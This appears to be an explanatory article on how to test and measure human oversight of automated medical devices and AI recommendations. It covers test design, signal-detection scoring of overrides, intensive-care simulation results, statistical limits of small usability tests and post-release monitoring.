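Without uneventful sessions, participants soon learn to expect an emergency. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, a simulation study of anaesthetists, acknowledges that its results may not apply to cases in which nothing happens and complacency sets in, because its scenario always led to critical incidents. To test for complacency, the manufacturer could run several long sessions with each nurse and put a subtle fault in only one of them.

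Developers can easily neglect handover and resumption. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* notes that researchers working on closed-loop anaesthesia have paid little attention to switching between automatic and manual modes. Testers should run the night scenario at night, in dim light, with nurses who have already worked several hours.

Tests of a home device need different participants. For an insulin pump, they should include people whose diabetes has damaged their eyesight or the feeling in their fingers, and parents who have to wake up to respond to alerts. If the alerts come through a phone, participants should use their own phones with their usual night settings.

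### What to measure

The manufacturer should record five things:

- **Time to notice** runs from the start of the fault until the user shows awareness of it, for example by going to the pump.
- **Time to act** runs from noticing the fault until the user completes the right action.
- **Missed interventions** are faults that the user does not deal with before the patient would come to harm.
- **Unnecessary interventions** are stops or overrides when the system was working correctly.
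- **The patient's condition afterwards** includes how long the simulated blood pressure stays outside the safe range.

The FDA treats speed as a meaningful measure only if it is clinically relevant, as it clearly is for a drug that wears off in minutes. Averages can hide dangerous delays. Suppose harm begins after eight minutes, 13 nurses deal with the fault in three minutes, and two take twelve. The average is 4.2 minutes, below the eight-minute threshold, but two of the 15 simulated patients came to harm.

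Measuring the patient's condition can reveal harm that measuring the stop alone would miss. For example, a nurse might stop a faulty pump within 20 seconds but forget to start the replacement. The stop would count as fast and correct even though the patient's blood pressure collapsed. Gaube and colleagues similarly define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

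Observers should also record close calls, in which a user makes a mistake but corrects it in time, and interview every participant afterwards. Some users do not notice their own errors, and others press the right button for the wrong reason, which would look like a success from the timings alone.

### Why override counts say little

Suppose two doctors each review 100 AI outputs, 10 of which are wrong, and each overrides 10. The first overrides nine wrong outputs and one correct one, while the second overrides one wrong output and nine correct ones. Both have an override rate of 10 percent, but the first leaves one error in place and the second leaves nine.

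Counting only the errors caught does not solve the problem, because a doctor who rejects everything gets a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, recommends mixing true but surprising statements with the errors and scoring false alarms as well. It uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones from their general readiness to object. The measure of ability is

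d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of wrong outputs the person rejects and F is the share of correct outputs they reject. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A person who rejects good and bad outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, however many they reject.

### Intensive care doctors and unsafe recommendations

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured both kinds of rejection in a simulated ward. Each of 38 doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart. A researcher played the nurse. The doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and a blood pressure drug for the next hour, then saw an AI recommendation and could change the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would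 stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and two proposed extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors would have stopped 83 percent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the 152 safe ones.

These figures give a d′ of about 1.5, so the doctors could tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones, but far from perfectly. Training them to be more suspicious would also make them stop more safe recommendations. With the same d′, doctors who stopped 95 percent of unsafe recommendations would stop about 55 percent of safe ones.

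In practice, unsafe recommendations should be much rarer than one in three. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 17 of the unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. About 94 percent of the stops would be unnecessary. Many of these might do no harm, because the doctor's own dose could be just as good, but each would take time.

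According to the study's abstract, doctors rejected 92 percent of unsafe recommendations. That figure includes cases where doctors would not have stopped the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion, which Festor and colleagues expected would usually lead to its rejection. The doctors would have let about 13 unsafe recommendations through, and they asked for help with about seven of these. They asked at a similar rate across all the unsafe cases (57 percent), so the requests do not suggest that they were especially doubtful about the ones they missed. Asking for a senior opinion also works as a safeguard only if a senior doctor is available in time.

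Colleagues can weaken oversight too. Each doctor had one unsafe case in which the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted a recommendation they had first wanted to stop.

The result for extreme errors is fairly reassuring, but the simulation left out some of the hardest parts of oversight. The researchers asked about every recommendation, so the doctors never had to notice unprompted that something needed stopping. In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, few doctors mentioned the AI's decline until the researchers asked. Festor's participants also had no time pressure and made only one round of decisions for each patient, in a single simulation suite. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate.

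The results are less reassuring in more difficult cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on six complex decisions. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3 percent of the time. If they had always followed the advice, they would have chosen it 31.8 percent of the time. They clearly improved on the AI, but almost 44 percent of their decisions were still not optimal.

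### What fifteen successes prove

Suppose all 15 participants in a test stop the device in time. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁵. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.18.

Up to 18 percent of users could therefore fail, even though nobody failed in the test. For larger samples, three divided by the number of participants is a good approximation of this upper limit.

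| Participants, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If 10,000 users each had to stop the device once a year, an 18 percent failure rate would mean 1,800 failed stops a year. A 3 percent failure rate, which is still possible after 100 successful tests in a row, would mean 300.

The FDA describes these tests as mainly qualitative, intended to find and correct design problems, and does not present its minimum of 15 participants as proof of a low failure rate. It cites an experiment by Faulkner in which samples of 15 users found at least 90 percent of the known problems with one piece of software. A test of this size can still miss rarer problems. If a confusing label causes one user in 20 to fail, there is a 46 percent chance that none of the 15 participants will fail because of it.

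Testing more people provides more information than repeating the test with the same people. If 20 nurses each stop the device five times, the manufacturer has 100 successes but learns much less than it would from 100 nurses, because a nurse who understands the control will probably succeed every time. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested, so 100 successes on weekday afternoons are weak evidence that nurses can stop the device at four in the morning.

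A manufacturer can start with 15 people from each group, fix what goes wrong and then test the most dangerous tasks on a larger sample. If even a 1 percent failure rate would be unacceptable, the manufacturer should redesign the device so that the patient's safety does not depend on one person's response.

### Monitoring after release

Ordinary use provides far more data than any test. Suppose 20,000 insulin pumps each lose their sensor signal and sound an alarm once a month, and 2 percent of these alarms go unanswered for an hour. The manufacturer could find about 400 unanswered alarms in the first month's logs. A test with 15 people would have a 26 percent chance of revealing at least one.

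To use this evidence, the manufacturer has to link the time of each fault and alarm to the user's response and the patient's later measurements. It should count an alarm as answered only when the user has dealt with the problem, since a half-awake user may silence the alarm and go back to sleep.

Logs are less useful for faults that the device never detected. To find these missed interventions, the manufacturer has to start with patients who were harmed, such as those admitted to hospital, and work out whether anyone could have intervened earlier. It should also review a sample of stops to see how many were unnecessary. Self-reports are not enough for either task, because users forget events or do not realise they made a mistake.

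Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat empirical tests. Repeating them after software updates and staff changes is sensible, and hospitals could also run short unannounced drills on a spare device connected to a simulated patient. If the night shift takes nine minutes to complete a drill and a real patient would come to harm after eight, the hospital needs to change its staffing, its equipment or the device's fallback.
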